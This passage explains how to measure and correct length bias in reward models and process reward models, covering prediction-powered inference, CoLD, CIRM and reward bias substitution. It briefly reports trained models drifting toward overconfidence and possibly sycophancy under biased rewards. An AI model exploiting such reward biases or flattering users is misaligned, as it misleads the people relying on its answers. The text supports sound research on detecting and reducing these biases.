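The uncertainty depends on how often the raters and judges disagree on individual pairs. Say the raters chose the longer reply and the judges the shorter one in 20 pairs, and the reverse happened in 5. Counting these as +1 and −1, and agreement as 0, the average difference is 0.15 and its variance is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275. The large set's choices happen to have the same variance, so the standard error is

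√(0.2275/10,000 + 0.2275/100) ≈ 0.048.

The 95% range runs from about 0.41 to 0.59. The judges' 100 verdicts alone would give 0.51 with a standard error of 0.050, so the 10,000 ordinary labels added almost nothing.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of correction into a general method. It uses a small set of true labels to correct a model's predictions on a large set. The method gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without assuming anything about the model. More accurate predictions make the intervals narrower.

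Bad predictions can make the simple subtraction worse than no correction at all. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight λ, which the method chooses from the data. For an average, the estimate becomes

reference average + λ × (signal average on the large set − signal average on the audited set).

With λ = 1 this is the subtraction above, and with λ = 0 it does not use the cheap labels. The table shows three patterns of disagreement that would each produce averages of 0.66 and 0.51. For comparison, the standard error from the reference labels alone is 0.050.

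| Only raters chose the longer reply | Only judges chose the longer reply | Standard error, λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pairs | 0 pairs | 0.036 | 0.77 | 0.034 |
| 20 pairs | 5 pairs | 0.048 | 0.54 | 0.043 |
| 32 pairs | 17 pairs | 0.069 | 0.02 | 0.050 |

In the bottom row, the raters' choices are almost unrelated to the judges', and the best weight is close to zero. In the top row, the raters have the same bias of 0.15 but otherwise follow the judges exactly. Finer labels that keep the whole bias can therefore still be useful if they follow the judges more closely from pair to pair, because correcting the bias then takes fewer reference labels.

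*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many reference labels a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as true labels leads people to collect too few. In this example, reaching a standard error of 0.02 would take 625 reference labels if they were used alone, or about 300 if they were combined with labels from the raters in the top row.

The method corrects the average of the labels rather than each label. To use the result in training, the team could subtract ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points, from the longer reply's lead in the reward model. That works only if the bias is similar across questions. If it is 0.25 on open-ended questions and 0.05 on factual ones, a flat correction of 0.15 leaves a bias of 0.10 on the open-ended questions and introduces an opposite bias of 0.10 on the factual ones. The team would have to audit the two kinds separately.

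### Modelling the unwanted feature

Another approach estimates how much of each score comes from length and removes that part. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025; not the ProcessBench researchers) applied it to PRMs in *CoLD*. They lengthened solution steps by repeating them or having a language model reword them, and found that PRMs gave the longer versions higher scores. In a manual check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95.3% kept their meaning.

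CoLD adds a small language model, the bias estimator, which learns to predict the part of a score that comes from wordiness. Rearranged slightly, its formula for the corrected score is

σ(b) × (r − c) − α × length,

where r is the PRM's score between 0 and 1, b is the estimator's output, σ converts b to a number between 0 and 1, and the developer sets c and α. The last term is a plain penalty on length. Suppose c is 1.1, a value that worked well in most of the tests, and σ(b) is 0.3 for a short step and 0.5 for a long one. If the PRM gives both steps 0.9, the first term is −0.06 for the short step and −0.10 for the long one, so the long step loses more.

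However, the direction depends on c. With c at 0.7, the value that worked best for one of the models that wrote the solutions, the same term is +0.06 and +0.10, so the long step gains.

The PRM and the estimator train together, and the product of their outputs has to predict whether a step is correct. Training also penalises any correlation between the PRM's score and length, and rewards a correlation between the estimator's output and length. To keep the estimator from learning mathematics, the researchers replace each token in its input with a nearby one in the vocabulary list. This preserves the length but little of the meaning.

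The table shows results when the PRM chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B, averaged over two sets of mathematics problems.

| Correction | Correct answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 398 |
| Penalty and estimator, PRM left as it was | 60.1% | 315 |
| Penalty and estimator, trained with the PRM | 61.5% | 258 |

The drop in length is partly due to the test's design. Eight of the 16 solutions were padded versions of the other eight, so a PRM could choose much shorter solutions just by avoiding the padded copies. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain that way, because a copy should be right whenever its original is. But padding half the candidates gives a length bias more chances to reduce accuracy, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary solutions.

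After the correction, the PRM gave much closer scores to original steps and the same steps after lengthening, which is direct evidence that the correction reduced the length bias. It also averaged 60.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that the Qwen team trained on the same human labels.

CoLD uses no reference labels to decide how much of the effect of length is bias. Zheng and colleagues note that very short steps often fail to express valid reasoning, so some correlation between length and correctness is real. Pushing the correlation to zero would remove this real part along with the bias.

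### Changing the reward model from the inside

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit a finished reward model without retraining it. Their method, CIRM, targets length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It works as follows:

- Run the reward model on 500 benchmark items and record how strongly each neuron responds.
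- For each feature, find the neurons whose responses rise or fall most consistently with it.
- Whenever the reward model scores a new reply, hold those neurons at their median values.

Both replies in a comparison then get the same values on these neurons, so a difference in length can affect the scores only through other neurons.

The researchers compared CIRM with a fixed penalty for each character. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX.

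| Reward model | Correction | Better reply is longer | Better reply is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| GRM | CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM improved both columns, while the penalty improved one at the expense of the other. But CIRM left FsfairX's gap between the columns at 17 points, while the penalty more than halved it. One would expect slightly less noise to produce a small gain in both columns.

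CIRM reduced the bias towards longer replies more in GRM than in FsfairX. When GRM labelled new training data, it chose the longer reply in 54.9% of pairs without CIRM and 51.7% with it. For FsfairX, the share was about 63% either way. The researchers suggest that CIRM had less effect on FsfairX because the search for the best settings selected only 1,900 neurons in that model, compared with 21,500 in GRM.

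Training Llama on the new labels raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.5% to 50.1% with GRM and from 49.7% to 51.2% with FsfairX, about level with the 49.6% from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The FsfairX gain can't come from a weaker preference for length, since that preference didn't change. With another chatbot, Gemma, CIRM slightly lowered the win rate with GRM.

*One Bias After Another* removes a direction from the reward model's activations instead of individual neurons. The researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations over concise correct answers from the average over long ones, and they remove the component along it whenever the model scores a reply. This reduced both DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and the newer models' penalty on them. It also reduced biases involving expressions of doubt and the position of an answer. It did not work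 well for sycophancy or the styles of particular language models, which a single direction doesn't capture well.

### When the bias moves to another feature

Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to vary together, so changing the reward for one also changes how much of the others the trained model produces.

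They derive the effect for a simple case in which features follow bell curves. Let g be the reward for each unit of length, ρ the correlation between length and another feature in the starting model's replies, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that model. Removing the reward for length changes the average level of the other feature by

−gρ/β.

Suppose g and β are both 1 and each feature is measured in standard deviations. If longer replies tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, removing the reward for length raises the trained model's confidence by 0.3. If longer replies also tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.2, its accuracy falls by 0.2.

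Something similar happened in a real training run. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every hundred tokens, and ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
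| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that tested only those questions would have seen shorter replies with no apparent loss of accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, though. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come directly from pushing the model to write less.

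The bias doesn't move to every related feature. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. This suggests a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, but Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their training runs.

They also retested a correction by Huang and colleagues, which uses regression to estimate the effect of length on the score and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Those correlations pool replies to different prompts, whereas Best-of-N compares replies to the same prompt. Among replies to the same prompt, the four newest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the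 correlation was stronger than before. Best-of-N accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

### Penalising length too much

A correction can also go too far and make the reward model score better answers lower for being longer. In CIRM's comparison, the same per-character penalty that reduced FsfairX's length bias gave GRM, which had almost none, a bias towards short replies. After Gemma was trained on GRM's penalised labels, its replies were about 10% shorter than before this training. They also contained more exclamation marks than when it was trained without the penalty.

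In CoLD, accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. On solutions by Llama-3-70B, the best setting subtracted 0.01 for every hundred tokens and gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 57.9% without correction. Penalties 100 and 1,000 times as large lowered accuracy to 56.8% and 53.7%.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version will help, or it may remove something of real value. Suppose a reward model gives 0.6 points for every extra hundred words, of which 0.2 reflects the value of a fuller answer and 0.4 is bias. A correction of 0.9 is too strong. A correction of 0.6 makes the score independent of length, but it also removes the 0.2 that longer answers deserve.

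Reference labels can supply the missing number. If careful judges compare answers of different lengths and value an extra hundred words at 0.2 points, the team should subtract 0.4. But 0.2 is an average. An extra hundred words may be worth much more in a legal memo than in a reply to a yes-or-no question, so one penalty can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

### Where to spend reference labels

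Finer labels can make a correction cheaper by showing where in an output the bias enters. Suppose the chatbot's replies have eight sentences of main text and a two-sentence closing summary. Judges check some sentences of each kind and find that the signal overrates main-text sentences by 0.02 points on average and closing sentences by 0.40. Over a whole reply, the excess is

8 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.40 = 0.96,

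and the closing summary accounts for five-sixths of it. Labels on whole replies could reveal the total but not its source.

The team can then concentrate its reference labels on the summaries. Say the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the main text and 0.4 in the summaries, and the team has 200 labels to measure the total excess. If it checks n₁ main-text sentences and n₂ closing ones, and the errors are independent, the variance of its estimate is

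(8 × 0.1)²/n₁ + (2 × 0.4)²/n₂ = 0.64/n₁ + 0.64/n₂.

If sentences are sampled in proportion to their number, 160 are checked from the main text and 40 from the summaries, and the standard error is 0.14. Checking 100 of each lowers it to 0.11. Proportional sampling would need about 310 sentences to match that.

Disagreement between signals can also guide which solutions experts check. When the Qwen team filtered its step labels, it discarded the solutions on which sampling and the model judge disagreed about the first error. A team with some expert time could have experts read those solutions instead. It would also need them to read a random sample, because errors that both signals share never show up as disagreements and a bias measured only on disputed solutions would not apply to the rest.

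Fine scores fitted to coarse labels are less reliable for locating bias. In the earlier example with *FRACTAL*'s averaging rule, padding received a higher fitted score than the useful sentence, so a team relying on those scores would have looked in the wrong part of the reply. The team can use fitted scores to choose where to look first, but someone should judge a few sentences from every part before the team decides where the bias is.
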